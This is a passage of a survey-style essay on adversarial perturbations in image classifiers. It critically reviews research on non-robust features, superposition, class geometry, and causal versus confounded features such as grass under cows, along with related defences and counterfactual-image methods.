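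None of this shows that the patterns are textures. A perturbation towards "cat" could add a fur-like grain, the faint edges of two ears or a slight change of colour, and a network could learn from any of these. One could test whether the patterns are textures by shuffling the patches of each perturbation before adding it to the photograph. If a network learned equally well from the shuffled perturbations, the useful patterns would probably be local and independent of position, as textures are. If it learned much less, the patterns would probably depend on layout.

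### Why useful patterns can look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical case in which a useful feature has little visible effect. The two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same feature variances $\sigma_i^2$. If the features are independent, the best linear classifier gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to $\mu_i / \sigma_i^2$.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 10. An attack limited in Euclidean norm therefore mostly changes the second feature, in which the classes hardly differ, so the perturbation looks nothing like the difference between the average images of the two classes.

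Under adversarial training, the classifier behaves as if each variance were

$$\sigma_{r}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attack and increases with the budget. At $1/\lambda = 0.25$, the two weights become about 0.69 and 0.33, so the attack now mostly changes the first feature. Like the earlier linear example of robustness, this predicts noise-like perturbations for standard models and class-like ones for robust models. In photographs, the features with little variation would include fine detail, because natural images have little energy at high frequencies. But a feature with little variation could be part of a faint outline as easily as part of a texture.

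### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran replied to this work in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Distill, 2019). He searched for perturbations that fool one network but not others trained the same way. These perturbations didn't transfer, and a network trained on the perturbed images with the target labels didn't learn to classify clean images.

This is good evidence that a network also has faults that don't correspond to useful patterns in the data, so a model without any non-robust features might still be vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the result also supports their explanation of transfer, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

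Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to get these perturbations, so ordinary attacks probably find patterns shared between networks more readily. But an ordinary perturbation can contain a part that works only on the original network, and that network's error could depend mostly on that part.

### Are the patterns useful to other learning methods?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a pattern can help with classification without being a real feature of the object. For example, if someone added a meaningless mark to every training photograph of a cat, a classifier would learn to rely on the mark. They therefore propose that a real feature should be useful under several learning methods.

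The researchers compared ordinary classification training with three methods that don't use labels. These were contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and training a diffusion model. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

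On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.79 for images matched to a robust network and 0.31 for images matched to a standard one. The earlier results of Ilyas and colleagues, which used classification training alone, gave nearly equal ratios of 0.85 and 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one learning method.

This conclusion is too strong, because the images matched to a standard network still look mostly like the random images from which they started. Training without labels doesn't favour a faint pattern linked to the label over the clearly visible object, so a method trained this way may learn to represent a truck well even though the image is labelled "cat". The experiment shows that these methods don't readily pick up the faint pattern, but the pattern could still occur in real cats. Li and colleagues also didn't use the relabelled images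 for this test, so it isn't a direct reply to the experiment that did.

Their transfer tests are more informative, because perturbations transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if both were ResNet-50s. So the features that attacks exploit depend strongly on what the network learned to do. These features could be shortcuts, but they could also be real patterns that only some training methods make a network use.

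Li and colleagues also doubt the robustness that Ilyas and colleagues obtained by changing the images. AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, reduced accuracy to 18.9% at a Euclidean length of 0.5, which is close to the 21.9% originally reported. With a per-pixel budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 12.4%. That budget allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, so larger perturbations probably explain part of the drop.

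### The same directions for classifying and attacking

Before the relabelling experiment, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argued in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that attacks use what the network relies on for classification. They treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value and looked for directions in which the boundary between classes curves strongly. Each direction is a fixed pattern that one can add to any image.

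The same directions affected many different images in similar ways. On CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting one pattern, described as "stray gashes", changed a network's prediction from "bird" to "frog". The class score followed nearly the same curve for most images, whatever they contained.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the part of each image that lay along selected directions. Keeping a relatively small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while keeping the flattest directions preserved little. Perturbations from several common attacks also lay mostly along the strongly curved directions. An attack confined to directions that the network hardly used needed a much larger perturbation to succeed.

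Some of this follows from the definitions, since removing patterns to which a network is insensitive will hardly change its output. It is more surprising that so few directions are enough and that they are shared between images. The directions also worked almost as well on test images as on training images, which suggests that they reflect real regularities in the data.

If a network classifies images using the same directions that perturbations exploit, suppressing some of those directions should reduce accuracy without removing the vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking each image to 100 pixels wide and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and perturbations made for the original network now changed 41.7% of its answers instead of all of them. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the share of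 changed answers to 88.3%.

By this account, a perturbation should look like a mixture of the patterns the network responds to most strongly. Jetley and colleagues found that these patterns were low-level structures with no obvious connection to the class. They could be parts of textures, but each pattern is a fixed direction, which also specifies where each stripe or edge lies. A texture detector that ignores position would respond to many shifted copies of a pattern, so it would probably show up as a group of directions rather than a single one.

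### Small parts of recognisable patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as the whiskers of a cat, rather than to artefacts in the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

To test whether perturbations use real patterns in the data or faults of the model, researchers trained networks on relabelled images and tested them on images matched to a robust network. The networks should have learned only non-robust features, but only robust features should predict the class in the test images. If the networks still did better than chance, their non-robust features must respond to patterns that accompany the robust ones.

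With random targets, a CIFAR-10 network classified 21% to 23% of these test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With shifted targets, which guard against leakage, accuracy was only 11% to 14%. On a set of nine broad ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, the network with shifted targets scored 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 11%, which assumes classes of equal size. If more than half of the images were dogs, a network could score this high by predicting "dog" fairly often.

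The results therefore give the idea some support, but they don't show that most non-robust features are of this kind. Even the random-target network scored 46.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but less than half that on these.

If the idea is right, a perturbation should contain fragments of the target class that are too small or faint to recognise alone. Whiskers or the tip of a nose would count as local shape, and short stretches of fur as texture. Springer and colleagues also report that robust networks are better sources of transferable attacks than standard ones, as they predicted.

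### Features that interfere with each other

In a newer account, adversarial errors are a side effect of how networks store features. A layer with $n$ numbers can represent at most $n$ features in directions that don't overlap. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store more than $n$ by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

If two features have directions $\vec f_i$ and $\vec f_j$, activating the first by $a_i$ also appears to activate the second by

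$$a_i \, \langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle$$

Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. On an ordinary photograph, two of those features might be fully active, which adds 0.2 to the cat feature. The network can learn to subtract this much. An attack that activates all 50 by only 0.2 each adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$, as much as a real cat would. The attack can do the same in the next layer.

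*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that adversarial vulnerability increased with the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but left open how far this applies to real ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment using networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose as well. It dipped where features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

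They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced superposition. In the example they examined, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. So there is good evidence that, in such small networks, changing superposition affects robustness and robust training affects superposition.

Superposition is harder to measure in image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity using only a few features at a time, on ResNet-18s of varying robustness. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis think the only plausible explanation is that these networks have less superposition. But their activity might also be easier to reconstruct because it varies mainly in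 fewer directions, even if the remaining features overlap just as much.

They also counted active features in attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD increased the average from 126 to 351, as expected if it exploits many features at once. The fast gradient sign method increased it to only 128. If that attack also caused many errors, those errors did not require a large rise in the number of active features. A comparison with random noise would also help, since any unusual image might activate more features.

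If this account is right, a perturbation towards "cat" should contain faint patterns from many unrelated things, such as leaves, tyres and bricks, which would look like noise when combined. These patterns could include both textures and shapes. If the overlaps differ between networks, averaging perturbations over many networks should remove most of the unrelated patterns and leave those of the object itself. The averaged pictures produced by Menn and colleagues fit this prediction.

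The relabelling experiment is harder to explain this way. If a perturbation fools one network by adding leaves to a photograph, a new network will learn that leaves mean "cat", which won't help it recognise clean photographs of cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering features are useful in their own right. This would explain the result only if those features also occurred in real images of the target class, or if different networks packed their features in similar ways.

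### Classes that fill the space of images

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, gives the other recent account, which is geometric. It concerns the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. If this set fills most of the space of possible images, any photograph will lie close to it, so a small perturbation can move the photograph into the set.

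They sampled the set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. They then estimated how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th main direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust had about 250.

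The researchers also showed mathematically that the more dimensions an ellipsoid has, the closer a random point tends to be to it. In a space the size of CIFAR-10 images, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. In the real networks, random noise was also closer to the classes with higher dimension.

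The method itself partly produces this agreement, though. Random noise already varies almost equally in all directions. If a slight change to the noise is enough for a standard network to classify it as "cat" with high confidence, the finished samples will have nearly the same participation ratio as the noise. A high dimension and a short distance may therefore both measure the same sensitivity, so their correlation is only weak evidence that one causes the other.

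If a class can be reached in almost any direction, a perturbation needn't resemble that class, so it should look like noise. If the class has fewer dimensions, there are fewer ways to reach it, and the perturbation should look more like the class. As predicted, recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared in the samples of Salvatore and colleagues only for the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest dimension. On ImageNet, samples from lower-dimensional classes began to show textures and parts of objects. But these samples started from noise, and perturbations of photographs may look different.

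This account also does not fully explain the relabelling experiment. If every class is close, a small perturbation is enough, but that does not explain why another network trained on the perturbed images would learn to recognise real photographs.

### How far the evidence favours real patterns

One position is that adversarial perturbations are mostly features of the data, with bugs as the exception. The main evidence is the relabelling experiment. Nakkiran needed an extra term in the attack, which is consistent with this position. Some theoretical work analyses the data with an approximation to very wide networks, without training any particular network, and also finds useful patterns that people can't interpret. This evidence is weaker because real networks may not use those patterns.

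Transfer between networks doesn't by itself show whether perturbations use real patterns in the data or faults of the model, because two networks trained on the same task can have the same fault. The lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained models is also ambiguous, since it could result from losing useful features or from restricting what the model can learn.

Supporters of the features view also argue against superposition as the cause. If it were the cause, they say, deep, narrow networks should be more vulnerable than shallow, wide ones, because narrow layers have to pack information more densely, but experiments found the opposite. This objection is weak, because two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features could have similar amounts of superposition despite their different shapes.

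The features view explains more convincingly why a new network can learn from ordinary perturbations. The relabelling experiment doesn't, however, justify some supporters' conclusion that people may never fully understand standard networks in terms of features they can recognise. A pattern that looks like noise in a perturbation may still be a fragment of something familiar, as Springer and colleagues propose.

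## Can the pictures show whether a feature is causal or confounded?

A pattern can predict the class in real photographs and still have nothing to do with the object. Grass predicts cows because people photograph most cows in pastures. A perturbation may help show that a network's score depends on the grass. It can't show why grass and cows appear together, because that depends on how the photographs came about.

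### The network and the world

We can test whether a feature affects the network's score by changing some pixels, leaving the rest of the input alone and comparing the new score with the old one. Whether the feature belongs to the class depends on the world, not on the network. A causal feature goes with the class because of what makes an object a member of it, as a cow's body does. A confounded feature predicts the class only because both are linked to a third factor, in this case the place.

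In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second:

$$\begin{array}{ccccccc} & & & & \text{place} & & \\ & & & \swarrow & & \searrow & \\ \text{label} & \leftarrow & \text{animal} & & & & \text{ground} \\ & & & \searrow & & \swarrow & \\ & & & & \text{image} & \rightarrow & \text{score} \end{array}$$

An attack changes the image directly, so it tests how the image affects the score. It doesn't change the place, the animal or the ground, so it provides no evidence about how those three are connected.

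Suppose half of the photographs were taken in pastures and half on beaches. The pasture photographs all have grass, and 80% show a cow. The beach photographs have only sand, and 10% show a cow. Since 45% of all the photographs show a cow, seeing grass raises the probability of a cow from 45% to 80%. But laying turf on a beach wouldn't make a cow more likely to be there. Once we know the place, we can't learn anything more from the ground about whether a cow is present, though we can still recognize a cow by its body in either place.

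Researchers use "causal" both for features that affect a classifier's output and for features that are causally related to the thing being classified. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), a method for detecting adversarial images, determines which filters are causal by removing each one and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class changes. A filter that responds only to grass could be causal in this sense. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the classifier itself as the causal model, so its altered images can show which feature makes the classifier report a tumour, but not whether that feature is related to tumours.

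### A score with two parts

Suppose a network measures the body and the grass on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{body} + 1 \times \text{grass}$$

A cow on grass scores 3. An attack that lowers both measures by 0.05 reduces the score to 2.85. Now suppose a second network replaces the grass term with the larger of grass and 0.9. It gives the same photograph the same score and has the same input gradient there, so the attack produces exactly the same picture. The networks still treat other photographs differently:

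| Photograph | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 3 | 3 |
| Cow on grass, attacked | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Cow on sand | 2 | 2.9 |
| Empty pasture | 1 | 1 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0.9 |

If both networks answer "cow" when the score is above 2.5, only the second one recognizes the cow on the beach. Swapping the background reveals this difference because it removes the grass completely, while a small attack only measures the slope of the score near one photograph.

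A real perturbation is harder to interpret because nobody has divided the image into body and grass. A change in the lower half of the picture might weaken the grass or add a faint trace of another animal.

Even the swap doesn't show that grass is confounded. If the second term measured horns instead, all the numbers would be the same, although horns are part of many cows. The person who designs the swap must already know which part of the photograph is only background.

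### Texture can be causal and shape can be confounded

A zebra's stripes are a texture, and they stay with the zebra when it moves from the savanna to a zoo. Texture is therefore not inherently confounded, though researchers sometimes treat it that way. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, name texture and background as examples of spurious features, which predict the class but are irrelevant to the true label.

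Shape can be confounded too. BagNet often recognised a tench by the angler's fingers, which have a distinct shape but are in the photograph because someone caught the fish. Even a perfect measurement of how much a perturbation changes texture and how much it changes shape would therefore not show whether it exploits causal features.

A causal feature also doesn't have to make the object what it is. Painting stripes on a horse doesn't make it a zebra, and adding grass to a scene doesn't add a cow, so changing a feature and checking whether the true label changes can't distinguish a causal feature like stripes from a confounded one like grass. A better test is to change the third factor, such as the place, and check whether the feature still goes with the class.

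### Are non-robust features confounders?

Non-robust features are predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) propose that these features are confounders, such as local textures, small edges and faint shadows. They define the confounding effect as the difference between the ordinary prediction $P(Y \mid X)$ and the causal effect $P(Y \mid do(X))$, where $do$ means that someone sets the image instead of observing it.

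They then reason that a permitted perturbation is too small to change the object, so it cannot change the causal effect. Any change in the prediction must come from the confounding effect, which means that an attack towards a wrong class $\hat y$ maximises

$$P(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - P(\hat y \mid do(x+\delta))$$

This argument assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. A picture of a zebra still shows a zebra after a small change, but the change can weaken a network's response to the stripes. The network would then make an error because it measures a causal feature badly, even if it uses no confounded features.

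Tang and colleagues illustrate their view with 12,000 artificial images of triangles, squares and circles. Each image also contains small coloured blocks. In images of triangles, each block has an 80% chance of being blue and a 10% chance each of being green or red. Blocks are mostly green in images of squares and mostly red in images of circles. With five blocks, for example, most blocks would have the expected colour in 94% of images, so a network could classify most images correctly from colour alone.

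A PGD attack on a standard network mostly recoloured the images and hardly changed the shapes. On a network trained with Tang and colleagues' method, it changed the shapes instead. The pictures therefore showed which of the two features each network used. But we know the colours are the misleading feature only because the researchers designed the images that way.

The attack also had a budget of 128/255, which is 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. A change of 8/255 would barely affect a bright blue block, so the colours in this experiment are probably robust features by that standard. This makes the experiment a poor illustration of the claim that non-robust features are confounders.

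### An instrumental variable for images

The training method uses an idea from economics. Ability may affect both a person's education and their earnings, so comparing people with more and less education doesn't isolate the effect of education. David Card used how close people lived to a college as an instrumental variable. Such a variable affects the suspected cause $x$, has no link to the confounder, and affects the outcome $y$ only through $x$. In a linear model, if the instrument raises $x$ by 2 and $y$ by 6, the effect of $x$ on $y$ is 3 per unit, regardless of the confounder's effect.

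Tang and colleagues use a mask as the instrument. It keeps more pixels near one of nine centres and fewer further away, in imitation of the retina. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of pixels that mask $i$ keeps and $Y(x_i)$ is the network's response to the masked image, training adds the penalty

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \big\| \alpha_j Y(x_i) - \alpha_i Y(x_j) \big\|$$

The penalty is zero if the response is proportional to the share of visible pixels. The idea is that evidence from a real object grows steadily as more of it is visible, while a small confounding pattern is either visible or not.

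The masks have no link to the confounder, as required, because the researchers choose them without looking at the image. The other requirement is doubtful, because a mask hides confounded features as well as causal ones. If grass covers the whole photograph, a mask that keeps 40% of the pixels also keeps about 40% of the grass. Evidence from grass therefore grows steadily and mostly escapes the penalty, unlike evidence from a beak in one corner. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption covers only fragile patterns, not meaningful confounders such as the keyboard in a photograph of a monitor. The grass under a cow seems to be a meaningful confounder too.

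They tested the method with AutoAttack at 8/255. The mini-ImageNet images were 64 pixels wide:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | mini-ImageNet, clean | mini-ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 0.0% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.4% | 40.1% | 52.2% | 6.9% |
| Masks and penalty | 86.9% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.9% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 13.5% |
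| Masks, penalty and PGD | 81.4% | 54.2% | 42.9% | 19.3% |

The method matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without using any attacked images in training, but it did not on mini-ImageNet. It is less clear whether the robustness comes from removing confounders, because randomised smoothing, which only adds noise, did almost as well. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the masks alone gave 18.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding the causal penalty raised this to 23.1%.

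The defence may also look stronger than it is because it involves randomness. It averages several randomly brightened or darkened versions of each image. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 57.3% with one version but 37.9% with five. Tang and colleagues think using fewer versions suppresses more confounding patterns. But random changes can also make the gradients that an attack follows unreliable. They report that several attacks without gradients did less damage, which is some evidence that unreliable gradients don't explain the result. An attack that averages its gradients over many random versions would be a better test.

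They also drew perturbations for the standard network and for their own. The perturbations for their network had more visible structure, which they interpret as a sign that it had learned causal features. But training with random noise or a gradient penalty also produces structured perturbations, so the structure doesn't show that the features are causal.

### Class meaning inside adversarial features

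Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, apply the same idea inside an adversarially trained network. They take the responses of the last convolutional layer to a clean image and to its attacked version. The instrument is the difference between them:

$$Z = F_{\text{attacked}} - F_{\text{clean}}$$

They then train two small networks against each other. One turns the difference into features that lead to the correct class, and the other distorts the difference to make this as hard as possible. They call the first network's features causal.

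What these features represent can be examined by generating images that reproduce them. The supposedly causal features gave recognisable pictures of the correct class, while the distorted ones drifted towards other classes. In a photograph of a fence, red flowers turned into cockscombs and feather patterns appeared, so the result looked like a hen. Features derived from adversarial images can therefore represent classes, and here they included both local shape and texture.

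Kim and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to keep its features on attacked images close to the estimated features. This raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.0% to 46.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.8% to 23.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

But a feature with class meaning isn't necessarily causal. The first small network learns to produce whatever leads to the correct label. For a photograph of a cow, that might include more grass, which the method would then count as causal.

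A more serious problem with the instrument is that the difference $Z$ depends on things that could also affect the outcome, because an attack computes its perturbation from the image, the true label and the network's weights. A person's distance from a college, by contrast, doesn't depend on their ability, at least in principle. Kim and colleagues argue that $Z$ is independent of the error because adversarially trained networks keep some accuracy on attacked features. That accuracy shows that the networks are partly robust, but it doesn't test independence.

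They also need $Z$ to have no direct effect on the outcome. To check this, they passed $Z$ alone through the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0% for every network and dataset, which they interpret as a lack of useful information. But uninformative input should give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A score of zero means the output consistently avoids the correct class, as we would expect from an attack designed to push the image away from that class. The first small network could learn to reverse this push and would then recover the correct class without separating causal features from confounded ones.

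### Robust models can rely more on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues compared standard ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, half trained with Euclidean budgets and half with per-pixel budgets. They found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on confounded features. If adversarial errors came mainly from those features, the training should make networks rely on them less.

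One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and includes images with replaced backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste artefacts, so the drop in accuracy from the first to the second mainly measures reliance on the background. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained with a Euclidean budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

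Nine of the ten networks with Euclidean budgets had a larger absolute loss than the standard networks, but only five of the ten with per-pixel budgets did. Tests on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gave a similar result. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the kind of bird. When the background no longer matched, all ten Euclidean networks and six of the ten per-pixel networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer for this task, so the difference came from features the networks had already learned on ImageNet.

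These comparisons don't include an underfitted standard network, a useful control that Zhang and Zhu included in their tests of texture and shape. The robust networks might rely more on backgrounds simply because they are less accurate.

A third test is harder to interpret. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects, the robust networks lost more accuracy than their ImageNet results would predict. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious features. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, which alters their outlines, so a network that relies more on shape could do worse without relying more on the background.

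### Why an attack budget can favour grass

Moayeri and colleagues explain their results with a linear model that predicts a number from several features. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error on clean data, the loss under attack is

$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

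For a Euclidean budget, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For a per-pixel budget, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose body and grass always have the same value in the training data. A weight of 1 on the body alone then gives the same predictions as weights of 0.5 on each. The first set of weights has a Euclidean length of 1 and the second about 0.71, so training against a Euclidean attack favours putting half the weight on grass. The attacker then has to divide the budget between two features.

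The sum of absolute weights is 1 in both cases, so a per-pixel budget favours neither. But if the grass value is always three times the body value, a weight of one third on grass alone gives the same predictions and lowers the sum to 0.33. Training against a per-pixel attack then puts all the weight on grass. This fits the mixed results for networks trained with per-pixel budgets, although Moayeri and colleagues didn't measure the scale of the backgrounds directly.

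Moayeri and colleagues also added a confounded feature to CIFAR-10. They gave most training images in five classes a slight red tint and most in the other five a slight green one. The more reliably tint matched class, the higher the accuracy under attack on test images with the same link. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. They call the example contrived, but it shows that a confounded feature can make a network more robust.

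So a feature can be robust or non-robust whether it is causal or confounded:

| | A small attack cannot reverse it | A small attack can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A zebra's bold stripes | The fine grain of a cat's fur |
| Confounded | Bright green grass under a cow | Faint noise from the camera used for one class |

The view that non-robust features are confounders covers only one cell of this table. A robust network's perturbation may look like a recognisable object or scene because the network no longer uses either kind of feature in the right-hand column, but the network could still depend heavily on grass.

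### Testing a picture by pasting in an object

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used adversarial pictures to form hypotheses, then tested those hypotheses with ordinary photographs. They attacked a ResNet-50 with patches from BigGAN, a network that generates images. They changed BigGAN's internal values, rather than individual pixels, until the patch made the ResNet classify many photographs of one class as another. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discouraged fine noise.

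The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that it takes a bee with colourful balls to be a fly. To test this, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had given the original photograph a 55% probability of being a bee, and it gave the edited one a 97% probability of being a fly.

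The result supports the hypothesis much better than the patch alone does, because the traffic light contained none of the hidden patterns that an attack might have added to the patch. Pasting in an object also doesn't usually have such a large effect. In a separate test with random target classes, pasting in a small photograph of the target class gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

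However, the researchers tried up to ten natural images for most of their hypotheses, and displayed the six photographs out of 50 in which the target class gained the most. The 97% therefore shows that the effect can be strong, but not how often it occurs. The researchers describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. A stricter test would be to choose the object in advance and report the result for all 50 photographs. Pasting in a grey traffic light and a set of coloured squares would also show whether the colour or the round shape matters.

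The traffic light also doesn't show that the feature is confounded. Traffic lights have nothing to do with flies, but the two probably don't appear in the same photographs very often. The network may instead respond to the round lights because they look like a fly's large eyes. It would then be using a causal feature but detecting it badly. Looking for coloured circles in the training photographs of flies could help decide between these explanations.

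The test can be used to check hypotheses about a network, but it doesn't show what an attack at 8/255 exploits, because these patches covered a sixteenth of the image and weren't limited to small changes per pixel.

### Counterfactual images with causal guidance

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a photograph that changes the classifier's answer. Unlike most adversarial images, it should look realistic and contain a change that people can recognise. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to restrict the change to causal features. Their method runs a targeted PGD attack and uses a diffusion model to filter out noise. It minimises

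$$L(F(x'), y') + \alpha L_S(z, z')$$

The first term pushes the altered image $x'$ towards the target class $y'$. The second penalises changes in the features that the method has identified as spurious, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On photographs of sorrel horses and zebras, the method changed a ResNet-50's answer in 93.3% of cases, compared with 76.7% for an earlier method called ACE. For cougars and cheetahs, the method's rate was 100% and ACE's was 76.7%, and for two breeds of domestic cat, the rates were 83.3% and 80%. All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test sets may have contained only 30 images each, which would make the difference for the domestic cats a single image.

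The method needs to separate causal from spurious features before it can protect the spurious ones. Qiao and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, assuming that the two kinds are independent. But cows and grass tend to appear in the same places, so they are not independent in the training photographs. If they were, grass wouldn't predict the label and there would be no shortcut. The method also trains a classifier to predict the label from the spurious features, and that classifier could do no better than chance if the assumption held.

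The autoencoder also has no information about why a feature predicts the class. It searches for features with a strong effect on the label, and grass could be one of them. People can also disagree about which features are spurious. Qiao and colleagues give the shape of a traffic sign as an example of a spurious feature, but many countries make stop signs octagonal so that drivers can recognise them by shape.

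A guided picture can also hide the problem someone is looking for. When ACE altered photographs of women to make a classifier see them as older, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the link between age and beards in photographs of men. Their method avoids the patches, which makes the pictures more realistic. But if the classifier uses beards to judge age, the unguided picture explains the classifier more accurately.

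Comparing guided and unguided pictures may be more useful than looking at either alone. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, a stronger penalty made the method succeed less often. Qiao and colleagues conclude that many of its successes with a weak penalty had relied on shortcuts. They may be right, but almost any restriction makes the classifier's answer harder to change. They could test this by protecting an equally large set of randomly chosen features.

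*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) leaves people to judge whether a feature is causal or confounded. In its example, a classifier recognises smiles. One counterfactual image changes the mouth, while another makes a watermark more visible, which suggests that the classifier has learned a shortcut. The study also recommends making several different counterfactuals for each photograph, since a single one may change only the mouth even if the classifier also uses the watermark.

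This works because everyone knows that a smile involves the mouth and not the watermark. In medical images, people may not know whether a faint texture belongs to the disease or comes from the scanner. Scans of patients with and without the disease, taken on several scanners, could settle this, but more pictures from the same classifier wouldn't.
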